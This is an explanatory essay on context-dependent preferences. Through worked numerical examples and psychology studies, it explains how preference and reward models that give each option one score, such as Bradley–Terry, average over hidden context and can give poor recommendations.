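# Context-Dependent Preferences: Why Models That Average Over Situations Give Bad Advice

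## What a preference model is, and what counts as a context

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts or scores what a person wants, based on their past choices, ratings or statements. Streaming services and online shops use such models to pick recommendations, and AI companies use them to train chatbots. Most give each option a single score, but people's wants are often less settled than that. The same person can rank two options in opposite orders in different situations. Researchers call such preferences context-dependent.

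Suppose Ruth wants to watch a documentary when she is alone and an action film when friends visit, when a documentary would spoil the evening. Her streaming service records which films she played but not who was with her. After a hundred evenings, the list holds sixty documentaries and forty action films, in no obvious order. If the service uses this list to compute one score for each kind of film, documentaries score somewhat higher, so it recommends a documentary first even when her friends are there. A system that scores new films by their similarity to old ones could do worse. It might well put a docudrama about a bank robbery first, because its mix of interviews and car chases resembles everything on her list. Ruth doesn't want to watch it on either kind of evening, since she finds it too loud when she is alone and too slow when she has company.

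### How choices become scores

A service can collect preference data by logging clicks and plays, asking for star ratings, or showing two options and asking which is better. A person may also say, in a chat or on a settings page, that she likes documentaries. Economists call a preference revealed when they infer it from what someone does, and stated when the person reports it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) counts direct comparisons between options as stated preferences, so most of the preference data used to train chatbots is stated. Both kinds depend on context. Ruth's plays include the evenings when her friends had the remote control, and her statements depend on when someone asked her. The paper cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how people's reports of an experience can vary with when they are asked.

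Whatever the data, the usual model gives every option one utility, a number for how much the person wants it. The standard rule for getting from utilities to choices is the Bradley–Terry model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the canonical basis for reward models, the preference models that score a chatbot's replies during training. If *u(a)* and *u(b)* are the utilities of two options, the chance that the person chooses *a* over *b* is

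$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

The chance depends only on the difference between the utilities. It is 50 per cent when they are equal, 73 per cent when they differ by 1, and 95 per cent when they differ by 3.

To fit the model, the engineers start with the choices and look for the utilities that would have made those choices most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Suppose that on each of Ruth's hundred evenings the screen offered one documentary and one action film. She chose the documentary 60 times, so the best-fitting difference in utility is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. With that difference, the formula gives a 60 per cent chance of choosing the documentary. Only the difference matters, so utilities of 0.41 and 0 fit exactly as well as 5.41 and 5. With thousands of options, a computer has to search for all the utilities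 together, but the principle is the same.

The model now fits Ruth's record perfectly but describes her badly. Ruth is certain what she wants every evening, and what she wants depends on who she is with. Bradley–Terry treats choices as noisy reflections of an underlying strength, so it describes her as mildly preferring documentaries and wavering a good deal. Someone who chose at random each night, with a 60 percent chance of picking a documentary, could produce the same list of choices, and no analysis of the list alone could tell that person from Ruth.

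Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context, which they define as anything that affects a person's feedback but isn't an input to the model. They write utility as *u(a, z)*, where *a* is the option and *z* the hidden context. The data then show only an average over *z*. For Ruth, *z* is "alone" on 60 per cent of evenings and "with friends" on 40 per cent, so the documentary wins 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 of the time. The fitted model has no *z*, so it must replace Ruth's two numbers with one. Averaging over contexts means giving each option one score for all contexts, by whatever rule. The researchers prove that, for pairwise choices, these scores rank options by Borda count, which is based on how often each option beats the others. They think that preference learning nearly always involves some hidden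 context.

### Circumstances, menu and question

Context is anything besides the option itself that changes how much a person wants it. We split context into three kinds because each causes problems in a different way.

Circumstances are features of the situation: the time, who the person is with, and the person's role, money, health or mood. Ruth's friends are one example, and another is the day of the week for a driver who wants the fastest road on Monday and the prettiest one on Sunday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention roles in particular, since people have different goals and obligations as parents and as workers. For preference data, Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of annotators whose answers change with the day of the week when the model doesn't include the date.

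The menu is the set of options on offer. A guest takes a biscuit when the plate holds four but declines when it holds one, because she does not want to take the last. Her appetite and the biscuit are the same in both cases, so a model that gives each option a single utility cannot represent her choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the standard family of noisy choice models, which includes Bradley–Terry, satisfies a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available.

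That condition also fails for Ruth, who doesn't care what else is on the menu. Suppose she is offered one documentary and two action films that she likes equally. In pairs, she picks the documentary over either action film 60 per cent of the time and splits evenly between the action films, so a Bradley–Terry model fits every pair exactly. With all three films on offer, the same model weights the documentary at 1.5 and each action film at 1, which gives the documentary a 43 per cent chance. Ruth will actually pick it whenever she is alone, which is 60 per cent of evenings, but nothing in the pairwise data signals the error. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) contains a similar general result for one classical family of choice models, in which comparisons of two options cannot show which preferences rise and fall together, but choices of the best of three can.

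The way a question is put also counts as context. A shopper might buy a yoghurt labelled "95 per cent fat-free" but not the same yoghurt labelled "5 per cent fat". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list such framing effects among the systematic departures from rational choice that a noise term does not capture. A related problem occurs in training chatbots. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators compared some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that pooling the two parts turns the question annotators were asked into hidden context. A reply with full instructions for picking a lock may win when annotators judge helpfulness and lose when they judge harmlessness.

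Knowing the context helps more in some of these cases than in others. A service can act on the information that Ruth has company. The label the shopper read explains her choice, but leaves it unclear whether she wants the yoghurt.

### Basic and non-basic judgments

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic value judgments fits the problem closely, though he had moral and economic judgments in mind. In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, Sen (1967) called a value judgment basic to a person if no conceivable change in factual assumptions would make the person revise it, and non-basic otherwise. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (2004) reproduces Sen's examples in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*. Someone says that a rise in national income, at constant prices, indicates a better economic situation. If he would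 withdraw that judgment on learning that the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer, it was non-basic. His judgment against killing is basic if there is no factual situation in which he would regard killing a human being as justifiable.

Sen added that a person with only basic judgments would need no facts to answer any moral question he can answer, and that such people seem to be rare. The same goes for everyday wants. A diner with only basic preferences could order without knowing the time, the prices or whether she had already eaten.

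Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, applied the distinction to the comparisons used to train chatbots. They think many of these, perhaps most, call for non-basic judgments. The better answer to a technical question may depend on the asker's education, to a medical question on whether the asker is a doctor, and to an etiquette question on where the asker lives. Annotators who lack this information have to make assumptions, which can end up in the model. Pitis and colleagues also point out that annotators agree on such comparisons only about 65 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. That figure is weaker evidence of missing context than it looks, since carelessness and differences of taste lower agreement too.

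A better argument for "most" is to apply Sen's question to ordinary records. Ruth no longer wants the documentary she chose once the doorbell rings. A five-star rating for a hotel beside the conference centre does not carry over to a family holiday, and last night's takeaway order is a poor guide to what she wants an hour after dinner. A few entries seem to hold everywhere, such as the refusal of meat by a vegetarian who objects to killing animals, but they are hard to find in a list of clicks. This argument rests on examples, but we don't need a precise share to accept that most entries are non-basic.

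Sen cautions that a judgment can include its own condition, as Lovera Nieto (2022) explains in *Elucidating the Role of Value Judgments in Normative Economics*. If I hold that I should put on sunscreen on summer days, recommending something else in winter does not make that judgment non-basic. "A documentary when I am alone" has the same form, so what Ruth watches with friends does not contradict it. Her record looks inconsistent because the service recorded that she chose a documentary but not that she was alone.

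Restoring the condition may not be enough, since Ruth alone with a fever might want a cartoon. Sen held that we can show a judgment is non-basic by finding a fact that overturns it, but can never show that it is basic, because nobody has considered all conceivable circumstances. If Sen is right, a designer can discover that a list of contexts is too short but can never prove that it is long enough. Sen's test is also less useful for the yoghurt, because both labels state the same fact, so no change in factual assumptions separates the two choices.

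### One person, many people, and tastes that change

A preference model can average across people as well as across one person's evenings. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns from everyone's pooled feedback to mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but badly hurts the students who depend on it.

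In the notation above, *z* is now a student's income, where for Ruth it was her company. The mathematics covers both because it depends only on the share of the data that comes from each value of *z*, not on whether those values belong to one person or several. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of two users, one who prefers a formal reply and one who prefers a casual one. A shared model scores the replies about equally and satisfies neither user. The numbers would be the same if both preferences came from one man who writes to his employer in the morning and to his sister at night.

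The remedies do differ. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a separate reward function for each type of person and investigates whether a model can infer a newcomer's from a few choices. That would help the low-income students but do little for Ruth, because all hundred evenings would go into her one function unless her request mentioned the friends. Different people also have competing interests, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to pull the model their way. When many people must share one output, some may have to compromise. Ruth is in only one situation at a time, so a service that recognised the situation would often not need to compromise.

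A lasting change in a person's tastes is different from a change in context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several sources of lasting change, including learning, reflection, drift and deliberate effort, as when someone practises an art form in order to appreciate it better. If Ruth grows tired of documentaries over a year, her old choices are out of date and a model should give them less weight. If her friends stay for a fortnight, her old choices will apply again when they leave. A system that favours recent data would treat both cases alike and get the second one wrong. The practical test is whether the old choice comes back when the old circumstances do. It won't always give a clear answer, because people also adapt to the conditions they live in, and a situation that lasts long enough can change their tastes.

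A single score is harmless when every context yields the same ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also defend it for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh price against quality or time against comfort. The questions are therefore when averaging over contexts does harm, how much, and what could replace it. A service might record the context, infer it or ask Ruth, but it would also need a way to choose which context should count. Suppose Ruth said on Sunday that she wanted to watch fewer action films, and on Tuesday, alone and exhausted, she reaches for one. Even if the service knew everything about both moments, it would still have to decide which to follow.

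## How people's choices change with the situation and the options on offer

Ruth is invented, and her tastes switch more cleanly than most people's do. The evidence about real people comes mainly from psychologists and marketing researchers, who change one thing about a choice and keep the rest the same. They have changed the options on offer, the chooser's hunger, the delay before the choice takes effect, or just the wording of the question. Choices shifted in many of these studies but not in all, and one well-known effect of changing the options often disappears when people see pictures instead of numbers. The shifts also have different causes, and a preference model should not treat a shift caused by hunger like one caused by page layout.

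### Adding a third option

A new option tends to take most of its share from the options it resembles, which researchers call the similarity effect. Ruth's earlier choices are an example. When a second action film was added to the screen, the documentary kept its 60 per cent share and the two action films split the other 40 equally. The odds of her choosing the documentary over the first action film therefore rose from 60:40 to 60:20, a change that independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out.

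Neither of the old films gained from the newcomer, though. The documentary stood still and the first action film lost half its share. A weaker rule, called regularity, forbids only gains: adding an option can never raise the chance that someone picks one of the options already there. If menu *A* is part of a larger menu *B*, then for every option *x* in *A*

$$P(x \text{ from } A) \ge P(x \text{ from } B)$$

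Regularity helps distinguish the effect of hidden circumstances from the effect of the menu. Suppose Ruth has one fixed ranking of films when she is alone, another when she is with friends and a third when she is ill. On any given evening, an extra film either tempts her away from her old choice or makes no difference. So whatever the mix of evenings, adding a film cannot make her choose any of the old ones more often. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, make the same point about groups, whose choices satisfy regularity if every member has stable utilities. If regularity is violated even though the menu didn't vary with people's circumstances, the menu itself must have changed what they chose.

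In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) had 153 business students choose among cars, beers, restaurants, lotteries, camera film and television sets, with each option described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while its rival cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a third beer, a decoy, which cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. The decoy is plainly worse than the first beer, which is better at the same price, but not plainly worse than the rival, which costs more.

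Nobody has a reason to buy the decoy, and only about 2 per cent of choices went to one. Yet adding a decoy raised the share of the option that beat it by about 9 percentage points on average, and one car's share rose from 44 to 66 per cent. This attraction effect violates regularity. The gain was largest, about 13 points, when the decoy was especially poor on the attribute where the favoured option was already weak, as the beer rated 40 is.

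Those figures compare different groups of students, but 93 of the students also chose again two weeks later with the decoys removed, so we can compare the same person's choices from two menus. Among these students the shift was much smaller, from 53 per cent for the favoured options without the decoy to 56 per cent with it. Excluding the few choices of a decoy, 109 of 541 choices differed between the two sittings, 69 in the direction of the attraction effect and 40 against it. A fifth of the choices changed, but the decoy accounts for a net 29 of them, or about 5 per cent of the 541. The rest looks like ordinary inconsistency. Huber and colleagues suspect that some students repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect. Even so, a decoy may noticeably change an option's market share while having little effect on any particular customer's choice.

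An option can also gain share by becoming the middle one, which is called the compromise effect. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, gave 372 students choices in five product categories and found that an option's share was, on average, 17.5 percentage points larger when it lay between two others. Simonson and Tversky ran a similar test with Minolta cameras, using pictures and prices from a shop's catalogue. When 106 students chose between a $169.99 camera and a $239.99 one, they split evenly. When another 115 students could also choose a $469.99 model, 22 per cent chose the cheapest camera, 57 per cent the middle one and 21 per cent the most expensive.

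The odds of choosing the middle camera over the cheapest rose from even to about 2.6 to 1, which again violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The middle camera's share rose from 50 to 57 per cent, which would also violate regularity if the rise were real, but in samples of this size it could be chance. Simonson and Tversky note that a compromise effect need not break regularity. They tested a different rule, betweenness, which holds that adding an option at one end of the range should reduce the middle option's share proportionally more than the share of the option at the far end. People with stable utilities would obey betweenness under conditions that they call very plausible. In this study, adding the expensive camera instead reduced the cheapest camera's share the most.

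In one of Simonson's tests, students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2 per cent chance of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4 per cent chance. The questionnaire also described a third battery that was unavailable. The 12-hour battery was chosen by 66 per cent of students when the third was a safer 10-hour battery, but by only 40 per cent when it was a riskier 16-hour one. *Experimental evidence of context-dependent preferences in risk-free settings* reports the compromise effect among participants who made binding purchases in a laboratory, so the effect is not limited to hypothetical choices.

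In *Context-Dependent Preferences*, Tversky and Simonson (1993) proposed a model in which an option's value is the sum of two parts. One part depends on the background, such as options the person has seen before, and the other depends on how the option compares with each of the other options on offer. A shop using such a model couldn't store one fixed score for a camera, because the camera's value can change with the background and the other options.

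### Decoys and photographs

Popular books often describe the attraction effect. In *Predictably Irrational*, the psychologist Dan Ariely reported that a decoy raised the share of students in a business class choosing one option from 32 to 84 per cent. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, could not reproduce that result. They suspected that the effect depended on describing every attribute by a number, as most of the experiments did, whereas a person buying a television usually looks at the picture.

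In 19 studies, with between 68 and 681 participants each, people could see or taste at least one attribute of the options, or learn about it without numbers. None of the studies showed an attraction effect. In one, people tasted cherry Kool-Aid, grape Kool-Aid and a watered-down grape that should have made the normal grape more appealing. The share choosing normal grape fell from 53 to 39 per cent instead of rising, though the drop narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

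Frederick and colleagues then presented the same options in different ways. The gambles offered either a good chance of a modest prize or a small chance of a large one, and people saw the chances either as percentages or as the shaded part of a wheel. For the televisions, they saw picture quality as either a number or a sample image. The table shows the share of people who chose the option the decoy was meant to help.

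| Choice and sample | Display | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 507 people | Percentages | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, 507 people | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, 791 people | Percentages | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, 791 people | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions, 240 people | Quality rating | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions, 240 people | Image | 53% | 35% |

When the options were described with numbers, the decoy worked every time. With pictures, it had no effect on the gambles and seemed to backfire for the televisions, but the backfiring disappeared when the researchers repeated the television study online with about 4,000 people. The results without decoys are just as relevant to a preference model, because replacing the percentages with a wheel raised the risky gamble's share by 10 points in one study and 13 in the other.

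Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported 91 tests across 23 kinds of product and found a reliable effect in 11. Most of the tests that failed to find one used pictures or verbal descriptions. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that year that the effect occurs only when the chooser is close to indifferent between the two main options and gives the two attributes about equal weight, the decoy is not too unattractive, and it is easy to see which option beats the decoy.

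The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the effect considerably. Someone who loves cherry and dislikes grape would not show it, and most shoppers are not close to indifferent about most things. Later results also fit a narrow effect. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2017) found it when they plotted the options as points on a chart, where people can still read off exact positions. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021) found no effect in naturalistic choices. Decoys are therefore a fair worry for a site that compares phone contracts in a table of figures, but probably a small one for a service that shows film posters. The compromise effect deserves more attention there, because it has been found with catalogue photographs, in the camera study, and with binding purchases.

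*Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, Brown and colleagues, 2013) reported all three effects in a simple perceptual task unrelated to shopping. This would suggest that the effects reflect something basic about how people compare things. But Frederick and colleagues report that they could not replicate the paper's attraction effect, so that result is weak evidence.

### Hunger, delay and an audience

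Ruth's case is about circumstances, and studies of these follow individuals more closely. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) had about 200 employees in Amsterdam choose a snack that would arrive a week later. The options included fruit and less healthy snacks such as chocolate bars. The researchers asked some people just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, and varied the delivery time in the same way.

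Among people who were hungry when they chose, 78 per cent picked an unhealthy snack for a time when they would be hungry, and 42 per cent picked one for a time when they would be full. Among people who had just eaten, the figures were 56 and 26 per cent. Choosing for a time when they would be hungry rather than full raised the share by 30 to 36 percentage points, and being hungry when they chose raised it by 16 to 22.

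The first increase makes sense, since a hungry person may well want something more filling. The second is harder to justify, because this afternoon's hunger will be gone by next week. When the snacks arrived, the researchers let everyone choose again, and many who had ordered fruit took something less healthy. A service that used only the advance orders would overestimate how much fruit these people eat. If it used only the final choices, it would have no record that they had meant to eat more.

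Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) found a weaker version of this pattern in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, which followed customers of an online DVD rental company for four months. Customers kept documentaries and similar worthy films longer than action films, though the difference shrank as they gained experience with the service. When they had rented the worthier of two films first, they were also slightly more likely to return the two in reverse order, by about 1.3 percentage points on a baseline of 12 per cent. The effect is modest, but it comes from ordinary behaviour and from comparing customers with themselves. It means that a film someone put on a list last week is a slightly worse guide to what they want to watch tonight than it appears.

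Expecting to be judged by others can also affect what people choose. In the experiment with the 372 students, Simonson promised half of them confidentiality. He told the others that a booklet would list their choices by name and that the class would evaluate them. When a decoy favoured the more expensive beer, 67 per cent of the students promised confidentiality chose it, compared with 87 per cent of those who expected an audience. The attraction effect was stronger overall among students who expected an audience, which Simonson explains by their need for a reason that others will accept. They can defend an option as plainly better than the decoy whatever their classmates' tastes are. The audience made almost no difference to the compromise effect.

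If people respond to a decoy more when others are watching, a designer will have trouble correcting separately for the options on offer and for the presence of others, because the correction for the options depends on whether anyone is watching.

### Asking in different ways

Even when the options and the situation stay the same, people may rank two things in opposite orders depending on how they give their answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets with nearly equal average gains. For example, one bet might give a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The other would give a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94.

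Participants first chose which bet they would rather play, and later set a price on each one separately. Many chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people setting a price start from the amount to be won, here $16, and do not adjust it far enough for the chance of losing. Models trained on these people's prices would rank the bets in the opposite order from models trained on their choices, and more data of either kind would only increase each model's confidence in its ranking.

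*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) showed that people's preferences can reverse depending on whether they judge options together or alone. One music dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while another had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. On average, people who saw both would pay $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller, while people who saw only one would pay $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. A torn cover is easy to judge by itself, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with twice as many.

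The same mismatch can occur in chatbot training. An annotator who compares two replies side by side can notice that one includes a detail the other lacks. The user who later receives one reply has nothing to compare it with and may care more about whether it is pleasant to read. Hsee's dictionary study gives a reason to check whether people who rate single replies agree with people who compare pairs, though it does not show how often this mismatch happens with chatbots.

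### Sorting the shifts by cause

What a system should do about a shift in someone's choices depends on the cause of the shift, not on whether it involves the menu, the circumstances or the question. Sometimes the context changes what the person has reason to want, and sometimes it gives them information about the options. When it does neither, the choice is an artefact of how someone presented it.

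Ruth's friends change her reasons for choosing, as hunger does at the moment of eating. The options on offer can also change a person's reasons, as they did for the guest who left the last biscuit. Sen used a similar example with fruit. Huber and colleagues repeat an example from the psychologists Corbin and Marley, in which a woman is choosing between two hats in a small town. If the shop has a second copy of one hat, she becomes more likely to buy the other, because she doesn't want to see someone else wearing the same hat. Her choice breaks regularity but is sensible. She wants a hat that nobody else has, and a model that ignores how many copies are in stock leaves out what she cares about. Models can handle such cases by treating the relevant feature as part of the option, so that "the last biscuit" and "a biscuit" get separate scores.

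People can also learn from the options they are offered. In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites a woman to tea, and she would rather accept than go home. If he offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she goes home even though the tea is the same, because she has learned something about him from the offer.

Srivastava and Schrater (2012), in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, work through a gentler case in numbers, which they take from the theorists Luce and Raiffa. A diner orders salmon when a restaurant offers salmon or steak. On hearing that it also serves frog legs, he orders steak. The frog legs suggest a skilled chef, and a skilled chef is less likely to ruin a steak. Suppose his experience gives salmon a desirability of 0.7 and steak 0.3 in cheap restaurants, and the reverse in good ones. If *p* is his probability that this restaurant is cheap, then

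$$R(\text{salmon}) = 0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$$

$$R(\text{steak}) = 0.3p + 0.7(1-p)$$

With only salmon and steak on the menu, the diner assumes the restaurant is cheap, so *p*, his probability that it is cheap, is 1. Salmon then scores 0.7 and steak 0.3. If adding frog legs to the menu lowers *p* to 0.2, steak scores 0.62 and salmon 0.38. He switches to steak when *p* falls below one half. The diner also averages over contexts, but he uses the menu to decide how much weight to give each one. A model that gives steak one fixed score uses the same weights in every restaurant.

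*Learning What to Want* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2015) presents a fuller version of the theory, in which a past choice is a sign that an option was acceptable in its context, but not necessarily the best one there. The chooser may have taken whatever was nearest. This caution applies to choice records in general, whether or not the rest of the theory is right. In the theory, a person facing a new menu recalls past contexts according to how much their menus overlap with the new one, and estimates how often each option was acceptable in them.

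The two researchers conclude that decision theory has to give up the idea of absolute utility, but the frog legs example does not support so strong a claim. The diner could have a stable preference for well-cooked steak over salmon and for salmon over burnt steak, with the menu changing only his opinion of the chef. This explanation can be tested, because if the menu matters only as evidence, it should stop mattering once the person has the facts from another source. A diner who already knows how well the chef cooks should order the same thing with or without frog legs on the menu.

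Simonson and Tversky ran a similar test. They repeated the camera study with students who had first looked at five cameras, including all three from the original choice, and the compromise effect remained. These students already knew that a more expensive model existed, so learning about it could not explain the middle camera's popularity.

Another of their experiments separates the two causes more directly. Students first chose between computers on which extra memory cost either $4 or 50 cents a kilobyte, and then between computers on which it cost $2. Of those who had seen the high price, 52 per cent took the computer with more memory, against 18 per cent of the others. The researchers point out that this is reasonable, since students could use the earlier prices to judge whether $2 was a bargain. But they found a similar shift with gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or compact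 discs, even though students could not learn from the earlier gifts how much they would enjoy a book. Of the students whose earlier choices had traded each coupon against $5 in cash, 73 per cent chose the gift with more cash, compared with 47 per cent of those whose earlier choices had traded it against $15.

The evidence on what causes the ordinary attraction and compromise effects is mixed. Some shoppers do seem to draw conclusions from the range of options on offer. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, found that how popular people believed the decoy to be helped to explain the attraction effect for beer, cars and televisions. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* describes a similar theory of compromise, in which shoppers know roughly how their tastes compare with other people's and use the range on offer to work out what suits them. For example, someone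 who considers himself an average photographer might sensibly buy the middle camera. Srivastava and Schrater can also derive both effects from inference if they assume the right past experience, but this shows only that inference could be the cause. All these accounts have difficulty explaining why decoys also work on gambles described in numbers, because people are already told everything about each bet and learn nothing more from seeing a worse one beside it.

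A system should handle the three causes differently. When context changes a person's reasons, a past choice is good evidence only about similar situations, so the system should record the situation and use the choice where it applies. When the person infers something from the menu, the system should look for the fact that the choice depended on. If a poor kitchen listed frog legs to seem better than it is, recommending steak because the diner ordered it would serve him badly. It would be better to tell him the kitchen is poor.

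A choice that is an artefact of the menu reveals less about what a person wants. Huber and colleagues imagine a shop with camel-hair jackets at $100 and $150, where the $150 jacket isn't selling. The owner adds one at $250, which nobody buys, and sales of the $150 jacket rise. A preference model trained on the new sales would infer that customers now like the $150 jacket more, and would promote it further. Like the shop owner, a recommender system that chooses the menu influences the choices it then learns from. It can partly reduce this error by varying the menu and the display and checking whether a person's choice stays the same, and some learning methods try to correct for the menu statistically. If the choice changes, it would be wrong to store either ranking as what the person really wants. The two options may be nearly tied for that person, so it matters little which one the system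 recommends. They may also differ in ways the person cares about but finds hard to compare, as the two bets did. The system then needs another reason to favour one answer, such as what the person would say after seeing both.

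## What averaging does to advice, worked through in numbers

A shift in what someone wants affects what a recommender should suggest only when it changes which option is best. To see how much worse such a shift can make a recommendation, suppose Ruth's friends now visit on half of her evenings, and she rates from 0 to 10 how much she wants to watch each of three films. Film A is a documentary, B is an action film, and C is a light comedy that she enjoys fairly well on any evening.

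| Film | Alone | With friends | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A service that scores each film by its average recommends C every evening, although C is never the film Ruth wants most.

### The cost of not knowing the context

If the service knew who was in the room, it could recommend A when Ruth is alone and B when her friends are there, and every evening would be worth 10. Recommending C makes every evening worth 6. The difference, 4 points an evening, is the cost of averaging. In general, with *z* for the context and E for the average over contexts,

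$$\text{cost of averaging} = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_a u(a,z)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_z\left[u(a,z)\right]$$

The first term is the average value of the best option in each context, and the second is the value of the option that is best on average. The difference is never negative, because a service with access to the context can still recommend the option that is best on average.

Decision theorists call this quantity the expected value of perfect information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to use it in public health, where it sets an upper limit on the value of a study. One of the guide's examples of an unknown is the share of fine-particle pollution that comes from transport, and a single good study could inform a decision affecting many people. Whether Ruth has company changes from one evening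 to the next, so the service has to find out again each time, gaining 4 points when it does. If asking "Is anyone with you?" annoys her by less than 4 points, the question is worth asking.

Guessing can help too. If the service guesses her company correctly 80 per cent of the time and recommends A or B accordingly, her evenings are worth 8 on average. At 60 per cent accuracy they are worth 6, the same as with C, the comedy. Below 60 per cent, the service should ignore its guess and recommend C.

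If the service can't learn anything about the context, C is the right choice because it has the highest average and never spoils an evening. Pitis and colleagues use this kind of average as their target when the context is uncertain, because it satisfies axioms that an ideal annotator would arguably follow.

Averaging also does little harm when the context barely changes the ranking. Suppose A were worth 10 when Ruth watches alone and 8 with friends, and B were worth 7 alone and 9 with friends. The service would always recommend A, so Ruth would lose 1 point on the half of her evenings spent with friends, or half a point per evening on average. If A were the best film on every evening, she would lose nothing, even if she enjoyed all films far less in company. How much someone's enjoyment varies is therefore a poor guide to how much harm averaging does.

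These sums rely on the assumption that 10 points represents the same strength of preference whether Ruth is alone or with friends. This is easier to accept than the same assumption about two different people, because Ruth remembers both kinds of evening and can compare them. But it could still be wrong, and a service that got the scale wrong would also get the averages wrong.

### Learning from comparisons

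So far we have assumed that the service has Ruth's utilities. If she rated films honestly on this scale, the service could recover the averages by fitting her ratings with least squares, because the mean of a set of ratings minimises the squared error. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that regression on utilities recovers the average whatever the hidden context is. But reward models usually learn from comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons combines contexts by a different rule.

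As their theorem states, the fitted model ranks options by Borda count, the average chance that an option beats another one, taken over all the hidden contexts. The reason lies in how the fitting works. To make the observed choices as probable as possible, the procedure adjusts the scores until the wins that the model predicts for each option equal the wins it actually had:

$$\sum_b \frac{e^{\hat u(a)}}{e^{\hat u(a)} + e^{\hat u(b)}} = \sum_b P(a \text{ over } b)$$

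Here *û* is the fitted score and *P* is the observed share of choices. Both sums run over all the options, and comparing an option with itself counts as half a win. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of the score for every option, so an option with more actual wins must have a higher score.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts situational factors, annotator type and the rubric as hidden context, so the result applies to Ruth's evenings. The equation is much older than chatbots. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

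If Ruth is instead alone on 55 per cent of evenings, A averages 5.5, B 4.5 and C still 6, so C remains the best film on average. When she is alone, A beats both other films and C beats B. When her friends are there, B beats both other films and C beats A. Over all evenings, A averages 1.1 wins (2 × 0.55), C 1.0 and B 0.9. A Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks A first, and a service that follows it recommends A every evening, including the 45 per cent when A is worth 0.

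The average falls only from 6 to 5.5, but Ruth gains 4 points on each evening alone and loses 6 on each evening with friends.

This is hard to see from the fitted scores, which are about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. Scores that close together would normally describe someone who hardly cares. A service that shows only its top film ignores how small the gap is. Training a chatbot can have nearly the same effect, because it multiplies the chance of each reply by an exponential function of the reply's score, as Halpern and colleagues explain. If A, B and C were replies that a chatbot gave equally often before training, it would afterwards give A 38 per cent of the time with the setting that controls the strength of training at 1, and 93 per cent of the time with it at 20.

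In this example, most comparisons favour A over C, although C has the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case where the fitted model gets the order wrong even though the majority agrees with the average on every pair. Option K is worth 10 in 60 per cent of contexts and 0 in the rest. Option L is worth 3 in 90 per cent of contexts and 1 in the others, all of them contexts where K is worth 0. Option M is always worth 2. K has by far the highest average, 6 against 2.8 for L and 2 for M, and beats each of them 60 per cent of the time. But an option can rise in the ranking by beating a weak rival very often, and L beats M 90 per cent of the time. Adding each option's win rates against the other two gives L 1.3 and K 1.2, so the model ranks L first.

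The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, freely fitted score for each option. It also assumes that within a context the person always chooses the option with the higher utility, or tosses a coin if the utilities are equal. Real systems meet none of these conditions exactly.

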